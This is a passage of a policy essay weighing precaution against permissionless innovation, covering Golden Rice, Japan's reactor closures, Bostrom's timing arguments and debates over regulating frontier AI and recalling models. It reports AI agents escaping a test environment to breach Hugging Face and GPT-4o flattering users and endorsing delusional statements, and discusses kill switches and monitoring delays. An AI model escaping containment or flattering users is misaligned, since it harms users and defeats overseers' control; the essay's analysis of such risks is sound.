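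The comparison assumes an India where the rice was ready and approved in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call that claim "silly" in Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). As late as 2017, the institute developing the crop said it still had to breed the trait into suitable Asian varieties and show that the rice improved people's vitamin A levels. An earlier article from the university (2016) reports that they found little evidence that activists were to blame, because the rice had done badly in test plots. They also doubt that it would reach the children who need it, because many at-risk families have no rice land and commercial farmers may have to be paid to grow it. Meanwhile, the Philippines had halved its rate of childhood vitamin A deficiency with conventional nutrition programmes.

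Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, answer that regulation was one reason breeding the rice took so long. Developers had to get approval for a single genetic insertion and then cross it into local varieties. Testing several insertions at once would have been quicker, but the rules made that very expensive. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that the rice would be unnecessary wherever affordable alternatives work, but say vitamin A deficiency has persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite them.

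The reply explains part of the delay but doesn't justify counting it from 2002. Looser rules would not have produced a finished crop that year, so plant breeding accounts for some of the ten lost years. A newer estimate by Abi Olvera, covering 11 countries, attributes about 106,000 child deaths to the whole delay, with another 210,000 to 425,000 children left blind. It appears in Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026), an article by a writer who has argued against Greenpeace's position since 2000. Any such total depends on when the rice would have been ready and how many families would have eaten it.

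### Japan's reactors

A precaution can also cause deaths by taking away a technology that people already use. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates the effect of higher prices by comparing regions, because prices rose most in those that had depended most on nuclear power. People used less electricity as prices rose, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates about 1,280 extra deaths by 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the national total would be about 4,600.

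That paper also claimed that the closures had killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the journal version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), leaves out this claim. The comparison depends heavily on how one counts deaths linked to the evacuation. Officials have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, many of them among evacuees. The evacuation was a precaution, so one could count those deaths against either the accident or the response to it.

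The study compares the shutdown with a case in which the reactors keep running without another accident. Nobody knows how likely a second accident was at plants that might have had the same weaknesses. On the other hand, the study counts only deaths from higher prices, not those from the extra air pollution. Japan could also have kept the reactors closed and paid for poorer households' heating, which might have prevented many of the winter deaths. The government could reverse its decision, and reactors began to restart in 2015, but restarting them could not undo the deaths that had followed from the shutdown.

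### Bostrom on delay and extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written the best-known arguments on both sides of this question. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts from the idea that an advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of people around other stars. Each year of delay leaves unused the starlight that could have supported them. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay loses the potential for 100 trillion lives, even if all these people were biological humans rather than minds running on computers.

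Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who counts all those possible people should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of advancing technology as fast as possible. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses only about 1 per cent of it, while extinction loses everything. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.

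That result depends on giving people who may never exist the same weight as those alive now. Someone with a person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is still terrible, but the loss is about 8 billion lives rather than trillions of trillions. Delay matters far more, because one year is about a fortieth of the time an average living person has left, compared with a billionth of a billion-year future.

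Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this view implies for AI systems far more capable than humans. He compares developing them to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The condition is ageing and disease, which he expects superintelligence to cure if it goes well. The simplest model asks whether launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people now alive. It does if

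risk of death from the launch < 1 − (years left without it ÷ years left if it succeeds)

Suppose people have 40 years left on average and would live for another 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it immediately killing everyone was below about 97 per cent.

More elaborate models allow for progress in safety research, discounting, a better quality of life, and the declining value of each extra year of life. Bostrom still finds that high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay further, presumably because sick and old people have the least time to wait. For many model settings, the best plan is to develop a capable system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which makes sense if researchers learn most about safety from studying the system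 itself. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism and says he finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Other critics objected that the 97 per cent result would let nearly everyone die so that a few could live much longer, and that people would quote it in support of speed without mentioning its assumptions. Bostrom deliberately left a great deal out of the paper, so it doesn't retract the 2003 argument. In the online version, he says he had originally planned to analyse extinction risk from an impersonal perspective too, and that anyone choosing the best timing overall would have to consider factors the paper doesn't cover.

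One weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient chooses an operation for themselves, but an AI developer would be choosing for everyone, including people who would refuse. People also have different amounts to lose by waiting, since a ten-year delay might end an 85-year-old's chance of a longer life but make little difference to a healthy 20-year-old. The paper's huge gains depend on the assumption that superintelligence would extend lives by centuries, which nobody can verify before building it.

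### How much safety a year has to buy

The trade-off between delay and catastrophe is easier to examine with a simple break-even. Suppose a year's delay costs 10 million lives and a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. On lives alone, the delay is justified if

cut in the probability of catastrophe > 10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points

A year's delay that lowers the risk from 5 per cent to 4.8 per cent is worth the harm it causes, since it saves 16 million lives on average. These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

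| Assumption changed | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.125 percentage points |
| The benefits have only a 20 per cent chance of being real | 0.025 |
| Each death from delay costs 10 years of life, and each death in the catastrophe costs 40 | 0.031 |
| The catastrophe would come 30 years after the deaths from delay, discounted at 3 per cent a year | 0.30 |
| Delay costs 60 million lives, about as many as die each year from all causes | 0.75 |
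| The catastrophe would kill 80 million people | 12.5 |

Only the average expected benefit matters, so a one-in-five chance of saving 10 million lives counts the same as a certainty of saving 2 million. Discounting has no effect if the two harms would occur at the same time. It favours speed if the catastrophe would come after the benefits, and delay if the benefits would come later, as they might if new medicines took decades to develop. Many philosophers think a life should not count for less just because it is in the future, though it is reasonable to discount for the chance that a predicted harm never happens.

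The last row matters most for ordinary technologies. If the worst plausible accident would kill 80 million people, a year's delay must lower its probability by 12.5 percentage points to offset the loss of 10 million lives. Few safety programmes could be expected to achieve that, and most technologies threaten far fewer people.

How long to delay depends on how fast safety improves. Suppose the risk starts at 5 per cent and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, four times the break-even amount. Each later year cuts it by less, and after 14 years, with the risk at about 1.1 per cent, another year of delay would lose more lives than it saved. If research removed only a fiftieth of the remaining risk each year, even the first year of delay wouldn't be worth it.

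A delay that adds no safety leads to 10 million more deaths a year. It can also increase the risk, for instance if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, or if the technology would have protected people from some other disaster. Advocates of a pause therefore have to say what people will do with the time.

The same arithmetic can also be misused to justify delay. Olvera's total, spread over two decades, implies that delaying Golden Rice led to about 5,000 deaths a year. At that rate, a year's delay would be justified if it cut the probability of human extinction by about one in 1.6 million. Opponents could always claim a risk that small, and nobody could measure it. A claim like that deserves weight only if someone can explain how the technology might cause such a disaster and how waiting would make it less likely. Scientists have explained this for mirror bacteria, but not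 for Golden Rice.

### When a delay can't be ended

Wesseler and Zilberman describe a delay as a temporary ban and say regulatory decisions are "almost never final", since people can challenge them in court or change their minds. This makes a delay easier to correct than a catastrophe. But their model shows how a temporary delay can be extended repeatedly. Because of option value, a feared irreversible cost weighs more when regulators expect to learn soon whether it is real. With their figures, each dollar of that cost counts as $1.63 if the answer is ten years away and $1.89 if it is two years away. Opponents therefore gain most by raising new doubts shortly before a decision, which can postpone it again.

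Philippine regulators had ended the delay of Golden Rice, but in April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit to grow it commercially until government agencies submitted proof of its safety, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. This is the strong version of the precautionary principle. It sets no date for reconsidering the ban and doesn't define how much proof is enough. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision, and the court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2025). In June 2026, Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* referred to Supreme Court rulings that had exposed flaws in the country's biosafety rules. It also reported that regulators had approved a different genetically modified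 rice, so the country has not rejected the technology altogether.

A society can also lose the ability to use a technology that is still legal, because skills fade without practice. The United States never banned new nuclear power stations, but it built so few for decades that the builders of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had to relearn much of the work. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. This kind of loss can usually be reversed, but doing so becomes more expensive as experienced people retire and suppliers close.

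In the extreme case, a delay could become a catastrophe. In 2003 Bostrom defined existential risks to include outcomes that permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, so a permanent worldwide ban might qualify. Unlike extinction, though, a ban would leave people alive who could try to overturn it. How easily they could do so would depend partly on how the rule was written. A pause that expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it is easier to end than one that lasts until somebody proves the technology safe.

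## The exceptions that advocates of permissionless innovation make for catastrophe

Leading advocates of permissionless innovation accept that society can't correct every harm afterwards. Thierer added a section called "When Does Precaution Make Sense?" to the 2016 edition of his book because that was the question readers of the first edition had asked most. Accelerationists generally reject exceptions for harms that can't be corrected afterwards, whereas Thierer and his critics disagree about how wide the exception should be and who has to show that a technology falls within it.

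### Thierer's five criteria

Thierer thinks precaution makes sense when the possible harm is so catastrophic that people can't be left to learn by trial and error. A table in his book describes such a harm as highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He gives restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas as justified examples. He thinks precaution is generally a mistake when the harms are improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial.

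Thierer calls this narrower rule an "anti-catastrophe principle" and would use benefit-cost analysis to decide when it applies. The analysis must cover any new risks the restriction would create and whether something short of regulation would work. He separately argues for caution about human cloning and genetic experiments because they raise moral questions about what it means to be human.

He isn't consistent about whether a harm has to meet all five criteria. The book's table includes high probability, but the sentence introducing the table doesn't. He joined the criteria with "and" when he restated the test in 2019, but with "or" in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), where he also added harms that directly threaten life and limb.

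Kitchen knives qualify as an exception if a technology has to meet only one of the five criteria. If it has to meet all five, Thierer's own examples fail, because a bazooka can't threaten a whole society and the typical owner of uranium is unlikely to cause a catastrophe with it. Governments restrict both because a few owners might do terrible damage, while everyone else loses very little by going without. The five criteria leave out this weighing of harms against benefits.

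### The criteria applied to four cases

| Case | Highly probable? | Tangible? | Immediate? | Irreversible? | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bombs on open sale | Yes, with enough buyers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs in 1974 | Unproven | Yes, if the theory was right | No | For decades | Possibly |
| An engineered pandemic virus | Probably not, for any one laboratory | Yes | Within weeks of a release | Yes | Yes |
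| An AI system that escapes human control | Disputed | Yes, if it happened | Unclear | Possibly | Possibly |

Only the nuclear bombs clearly pass, and only if the regulator considers all the buyers together. Suppose each buyer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a bomb in any given year. A regulator that judged buyers one at a time would find each very unlikely to do harm and might approve them all. With 10,000 owners, the chance of at least one explosion would be 63 per cent a year.

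CFCs did not meet all five criteria in 1974, because the harm was slow and still only a prediction. A government that required all five would not have banned CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, as the United States did. By the time the damage was immediate, decades' worth of CFCs were already in the air. When harm builds up like this, a government that waits for it to become immediate misses the time when acting would have been easiest.

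The engineered virus doesn't meet the criteria for precaution because it is unlikely, although it might kill millions of people. Thierer probably wouldn't accept that result, since in 2019 he named gene editing as a technology that would need some controls in advance. The AI case is harder because experts disagree about the probability and timing of the harm. Under a strict reading of the criteria, that disagreement alone rules out precaution.

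### High probability

High probability is the hardest of the five criteria to defend, because there may be no way to prove it before a catastrophe happens. A record with no catastrophes only puts an upper limit on the risk. Ten years without one, for example, are compatible at the 95 per cent confidence level with a yearly risk anywhere from close to zero up to 26 per cent. Anyone who wants to show that the risk is high has to rely on theory, which opponents can dismiss as speculation, or on smaller accidents, which opponents can cite as evidence that the system copes.

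Thierer's criterion also fits badly with the anti-catastrophe principle he attaches it to. Sunstein proposed that principle in the 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, largely for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. If regulators must first show that a danger is highly probable, the principle no longer covers the cases where it is most needed.

Benefit-cost analysis, which Thierer makes the judge, doesn't require high probability either. Suppose a restriction costs C and would remove a share s of the risk of a disaster that has probability p and would cost L. The restriction is worthwhile if

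p × s × L > C

If the restriction costs $50 billion and would halve the risk, the probability that justifies it depends on the size of the disaster:

| Loss from the disaster | Probability needed to justify the restriction |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 10% |
| $10 trillion | 1% |

So it is reasonable to demand near-certainty before spending $50 billion on a $100 billion problem, but not before spending the same amount on a $10 trillion problem. Benefit-cost analysis does not inherently favour waiting. When Thierer says it generally cautions against acting in advance until all other options are exhausted, he is adding a presumption in favour of innovation. That presumption may be a good one, but he needs to defend it separately.

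The criteria can be read more charitably as factors to weigh, so that a very large harm can make up for a low probability. This reading would make them consistent with the formula and with Thierer's examples, but it would also make the exception much wider than it looks in his table.

### Bans, permits and soft law

In 2019 Thierer wrote an essay blaming the precautionary principle for deaths linked to the delay of Golden Rice and the closure of Japan's reactors. When some readers took it as a rejection of all rules made in advance, he clarified that the five criteria were a test for outright bans. He thought permits were somewhat easier to justify because they still let some innovation through, and that new drugs and large aircraft, which need permits, obviously deserved extra scrutiny. He also thought it would be imprudent to ban all new AI development because of a possible "Terminator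 scenario".

This concession goes further than the one in the 2016 table. If even drug approval doesn't have to meet the five criteria, there are many more options for a dangerous technology than banning it or doing nothing.

A year later Thierer applied the exception to threats to humanity's survival. He generally prefers soft law, meaning informal rules that nobody can fully enforce, such as voluntary standards, official guidance and agreed best practices. But he wrote that governments would still need binding rules for a true existential threat. He asked people to use the term "existential threat" carefully, since social media may harm privacy without threatening humanity's survival.

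By 2022 he thought autonomous weapons already met his test, and that some police uses of algorithmic profiling might too. Profiling can ruin a person's life, but it isn't catastrophic for a society, so he seems to have used the looser "or" version of the criteria here.

The exception then became weaker in practice. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer (2023) argued that bans and pauses on AI are largely futile because many countries would refuse to stop while their adversaries carried on. He considered a global regulator unwise and unlikely to work. He recommended that governments, developers and professional bodies communicate constantly, and that the United States match its rivals' capabilities. He suggested that soft law may be the only option even where more precaution might be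 warranted.

This does not strictly contradict the 2020 position, since a country can pass binding rules at home without a world regulator. But a danger could now qualify for precaution and still get nothing stronger than a voluntary agreement. Whether accepting that is realistic depends on the technology. Governments agreed to give up CFCs, but substitutes were available and nobody gained a military advantage by cheating. A treaty on AI would be much harder to enforce, which is a reason to doubt the remedy but does not affect how serious the risk is.

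### The case for a high bar

Advocates have good reasons to want a demanding test. One is that people can imagine a disaster for almost any technology, and in the formula above, a large enough L justifies any restriction, however small p is.

One possible defence against this is to ask whether anyone can explain how the disaster would happen and how restraint would help, rather than to require that it be highly probable. That test separates mirror bacteria from Golden Rice, and the 1974 CFC warning would have passed it.

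Another worry is what Thierer's 2023 study calls threat inflation, which means making people more alarmed than a disinterested analysis would justify. According to his book, alarm helps news outlets attract readers and campaign groups raise money, and some companies exaggerate a danger because they sell the cure. Established firms may also encourage fear of a new product that competes with theirs. People may then neglect serious risks because they are busy with minor ones.

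People do exaggerate dangers, but interested parties also play them down, as the lead industry and Merck did. A high bar for restricting a technology protects the public from exaggerated claims of danger but leaves it more exposed to exaggerated claims of safety.

Regulation can also create risks. Thierer asks whether attempts to control AI worldwide could create even bigger existential risks than AI does, for instance through mass surveillance or conflict between states. In an extreme proposal from 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, wrote that governments should be willing to enforce a worldwide ban by bombing data centres. Thierer overstates this proposal by suggesting that it might involve nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky did say that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war.

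A policy that might start a war should have to meet a very high standard. The same standard would make little sense for rules that require a company to test its model or report an accident, because they carry no comparable danger. Thierer's own distinction between bans and permits also supports holding different policies to different standards.

### Who has to prove it

Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. For an unprecedented catastrophe, that choice alone may decide the outcome. Suppose a restriction is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 per cent, and competent experts' estimates range from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

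The burden is also harder to meet without the evidence. A developer knows what its own tests found, as Shavell would expect, while a regulator knows only what the developer chooses or is required to disclose. If an agency has to prove a model dangerous but can't see the test results, it can't use the exception for catastrophe in practice. Anyone who takes the exception seriously should therefore support some disclosure before release, even if they oppose licensing.

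In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by requiring an intervention to be cheap, or clearly useful, even if the danger never materialises, rather than requiring the harm to be probable. They work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, and are concerned with AI systems that take over AI research. They say any intervention should target only development work that "could lead to serious and irreversible harms", and should avoid penalising cautious companies or setting up a regulator that others could easily misuse. Their recommendations include giving the government a better view of automated research and developing ways to verify international agreements.

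This approach is easier to apply than Thierer's test, because the cost of a reporting rule is much easier to estimate than the probability of a catastrophe. It helps less when the only effective precaution is expensive. Fist and Khan outline a stronger response, which would require companies to shift resources away from the riskiest research once it crossed a set threshold, but they aren't certain that its benefits would outweigh its costs.

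### More and McGinnis

Thierer treats permissionless innovation as another name for the proactionary principle, which the transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed in the mid-2000s as an alternative to the precautionary principle. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* quotes More's short version of the principle, under which policymakers should protect the freedom to innovate while "thinking and planning intelligently for collateral effects".

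More's principle is similar to Thierer's criteria. More also puts the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions, and wants them to count the opportunities those restrictions would destroy. But he asks for measures in proportion to both the probability and the size of the possible harm. He ranks immediate threats above distant ones and irreversible harms above temporary ones, but doesn't require a harm to pass every test before anyone may act. His principle gives some weight to an unlikely catastrophe, so it handles the engineered virus better than a strict reading of Thierer's criteria does.

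In *Accelerating AI*, a 2010 essay, the Northwestern University law professor John McGinnis took seriously the fear that machines might escape human control. But he thought a ban on AI research would be nearly impossible to verify and would leave the research to less scrupulous countries. He therefore wanted the government to fund research into AI that would be safe for humans, in the hope that it would be developed before dangerous AI.

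McGinnis's proposal to fund safe AI research is a precaution that restricts nobody, so the objections to regulation mostly don't apply to it. It also doesn't require proof that catastrophe is likely, since the research costs little compared with the possible loss. But funding safe AI doesn't stop another developer from releasing an unsafe one. The plan works only if the safe AI is developed first or can defend people against the others.

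### The exchange over Dean Ball

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in May 2026, he says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including pauses and bans. His one exception is for catastrophes that people cause by misusing advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. He gives four reasons:

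1. Mass death and destruction are very bad.
2. Defence against them is a central reason for having a state.
3. Companies have too little incentive to prevent losses larger than they can pay. Ball imagines an attack that does $5 trillion of damage with a model made by Anthropic, a company he values at $800 billion.
4. The state will intervene anyway once it sees that AI models can serve as weapons.

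The third reason is the judgment-proof problem. In this case, even if Anthropic paid out everything it was worth, other people would bear $4.2 trillion of the damage. The fourth reason should appeal even to someone who thinks the risk is small. Ball fears that security agencies would try to keep the most capable AI for themselves, and thinks libertarians have a better chance of preventing this if they first help define a limited role for the state. There was some sign of the problem a month later, when Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the government's escalating intervention against Anthropic, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

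Ball also doesn't extend the exception to AI systems that turn against humanity, the last case in the table, because he doubts it's likely. In an interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, he called it fairly unlikely and said he thinks about it mainly in terms of incentives.

He also rejects the most obvious remedies, nationalisation and licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities, Ball argues that nationalisation would cut companies off from foreign researchers and private capital. He argues that a licensing agency like the FDA would have to understand too many kinds of risk and would attract too much political pressure. He prefers private bodies that stand between the government and developers and check whether the developers' safety claims are true.

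Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, replies from a similar political position. In the version of this idea Stout examines, the government sets safety goals and licenses independent organisations to verify that AI systems meet them. Companies that take part may get some legal protection. Stout points out that the verifiers would need access to secret information and the power to withdraw certificates, so the state would still be heavily involved. The companies would also pay the organisations that judged them, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

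Stout would rather control access to the most dangerous capabilities. Providers could watch for suspicious use and check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive functions, much as banks do. Stout also wants defensive AI to spread as widely as possible, and worries that a few licensed verifiers would slow it down.

Identity checks target misuse better than a review of the whole system would, and they burden ordinary users less. But they work only while the provider controls access to the model, and they don't help with an accident inside the company before there are any customers, which is the kind of accident that became public two months later.

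### After the breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Thierer and allied groups did not conclude that AI now needed a regulator.

Mark Dalton argued in *Containment Failure* (2026), written for R Street, that the summer's incidents were failures of operational security, a kind of problem engineers have known how to solve for decades. He wanted AI companies to hire more security specialists and build better containment, and saw no need for more government oversight bodies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought existing law on cyberattacks was probably adequate if governments enforced and adapted it, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026). Klonick blamed self-serving hype for leading regulators towards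 the wrong fixes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026).

Branch (2026) drew the opposite lesson in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. Because OpenAI had chosen to run the test with safeguards switched off, Branch called the breach a foreseeable failure of private decision-making and asked for standards that courts could enforce. Dalton and Branch may both be right about the cause. If the problem is old and has known solutions, companies have less excuse for failing to solve it, but someone still has to check that they use those solutions, as Knight Capital's failure showed.

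In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger response, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, the bill would ban any AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.

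Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) for its prison sentences of up to 20 years, open-ended pause and new cabinet department. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours innovation, said in an ITIF statement (2026) that the ban would be "a profound mistake" because it would sacrifice medical and economic benefits. He accepted that advanced AI raises real questions.

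The bill is easy to reject under Thierer's criteria, because the first part of its definition depends on what a system can do and requires no evidence that it would cause harm. It is harder to say what rules Thierer would accept for a system that could cause a catastrophe but probably won't. In testimony to Congress in September 2025, he called for a national framework and warned against European-style regulation. His recommendations, as summarised by the R Street Institute, would stop states from regulating frontier models and have federal standards bodies lead a working group on any remaining conflicts with state policy. If Congress blocked the state rules without passing binding ones of its own, the exception for catastrophe would depend on voluntary measures, which Thierer said in 2020 would not be enough for a true existential threat.

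## Which frontier AI harms can be undone and which systems can be recalled

Correcting a harm afterwards means stopping its source and repairing the damage. With AI, people can often do only one of these. A company can switch off a chatbot within minutes, but that won't help a user who has already lost his savings by following its advice. Nobody can recall a translation model that anyone can download, but most bad translations are easy to correct. Whether someone can stop a model depends mainly on who has copies of it, and whether they can repair the damage depends mainly on what people have used it for.

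### Who can stop a model

An AI model's weights, or trained parameters, are stored in files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model, so its developer loses control over its use as the files spread.

| Where the model is | What the developer can do | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own servers | Switch it off for everyone | Whatever users have saved or done |
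| On business customers' servers | Cancel licences and ask customers to delete it | Copies that customers keep or can't easily replace |
| Published as open weights | Stop offering downloads | Every copy already made |
| Stolen | Call the police | At least one copy, in unknown hands |
| No longer needed, because its programs run on other people's machines | Warn the owners | The programs, until each owner removes them |

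A model is easiest to recall when it runs on its developer's servers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system fails, it blocks all output. The system covers only research, but *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had ways to take down the models that serve its customers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results.

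Those 35 seconds are a small part of the correction delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the work if they can't. If every stage takes the maximum time, the process lasts about an hour, and the switch accounts for 1 per cent of it. The process also depends on staff following it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026 a reviewer acknowledged an alert about a research run, but staff didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later.

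Even when a model runs only on the developer's servers, a recall is harder if business customers rely on it, because their products stop working when the developer withdraws it. Developers therefore usually announce a model's retirement weeks or months ahead. Some customers also run models on their own machines. Google, for example, sells a version of its Gemini models for servers with no internet connection, and it can't switch those copies off remotely. Recalling them would be like a car recall in which the manufacturer has a complete, current list of owners, so it should reach most copies, but more slowly than withdrawing a model from the developer's own servers.

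A developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights openly. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, then took it down almost at once because it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. People had already copied the files and soon put them back online. The team could still have tested the model and warned its users, but it could no longer stop people from using it.

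Stolen weights are usually worse than openly released ones, because the developer may not know who has them and the thief is more likely to mean harm. Leaks can have much the same effect. In early 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Theft can be easier to reverse than open release, however, because police might seize a thief's only server but couldn't seize every copy of a popular open model.

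Stopping a model may not stop the programs it has started. An AI agent that has to consult a hosted model before each step can do nothing more once the developer cuts off its access. But if the agent has already installed a malicious program that runs without the model on someone else's computer, that program keeps running. The owner of each infected computer then has to remove it separately, as with a computer worm, even if the developer never lost control of the model's weights.

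### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts releasing the update, and finishes the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of monitoring, the company decides that the model's behaviour is unacceptable. Late that night it changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem.
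- Monday 28 April: OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

The correction took about five days, compared with years for many drugs. OpenAI still had a working earlier version, and users didn't need to do anything to get it back. The company spent most of the five days noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

A staged rollout protects people only if someone measures the relevant harm. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. That was poor evidence of safety, because people tend to like flattery, and users' approval had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and thinks this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and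 relied on the favourable numbers.

Restoring the old version of ChatGPT stopped the update but didn't undo what users had already done. The update had endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health or encourage risky decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If one in 100,000 made a serious decision because of the update, that would be 5,000 people. Nobody knows the real number, and most of the harm was probably slight.

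The rollback didn't solve the underlying problem of flattery either. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was common across the industry and that fully fixing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. The earlier GPT-4o was more balanced but came from much the same kind of training.

A company may also find it hard to withdraw a model that people have grown attached to. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Some of the users who objected missed the warmth that critics considered dangerous. This is a small example of the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used.

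### What people gain from open weights

The permanence of open weights has advantages, even though the GPT-4o case makes them look reckless. An outside researcher can examine an open model's internals, repeat someone else's experiment on exactly the same version, and publish the results without the developer's permission. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and a security team can use one to look for weaknesses in confidential code. Nobody can take the model away from its users, which matters to anyone who has built a business on it or distrusts the few companies that control the leading closed models.

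Advocates also argue that open weights add only modestly to the harm a criminal could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but the assessment needs repeating for each new generation because developers can't withdraw open weights if it proves wrong.

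Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, and that people may find ways to make a model more capable after its release. They therefore want developers to repeat their risk assessments when new information emerges and to update the safeguards. A developer that hosts its model can do both, but one that has released the model's weights can't update the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

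Developers can test for the worst case before they release a model's weights. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Even then, it didn't reach the level at which OpenAI requires special safeguards. This kind of test gives much better evidence of the risk than a test of the model's normal behaviour, which any user with the weights can change, but it can't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

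### How long a recall protects anyone

Withdrawing a closed model protects people only until someone else offers the same capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. With that gap, if a company withdraws a dangerous model one month after release, an open model could do the same things about three months later. If it took thirteen months to notice the danger, as it did with rofecoxib's heart risk, the recall would come about nine months after open models had caught up.

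The estimated lag of open models behind closed ones is based on general ability, so the lag may be longer or shorter for a particular danger. An open model might match a closed one at mathematics and still be much less useful to someone making a weapon. A developer can also gain time by testing a model privately before release, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos.

A software company that learned of a model's hacking abilities could use three months to look for weaknesses in its own products and fix them. But customers would also have to install the fixes, and many had not installed the one that would have stopped the Slammer worm, though it had been available for six months. Biological defences usually take longer, because a new vaccine requires trials and factories.

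Because open models are only four months behind closed ones, some people think controls on closed models achieve little and governments should concentrate on defences. Others point out that the lag is this short because developers keep publishing open models, a choice governments could influence. But many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so American or European rules alone might not change the lag much.

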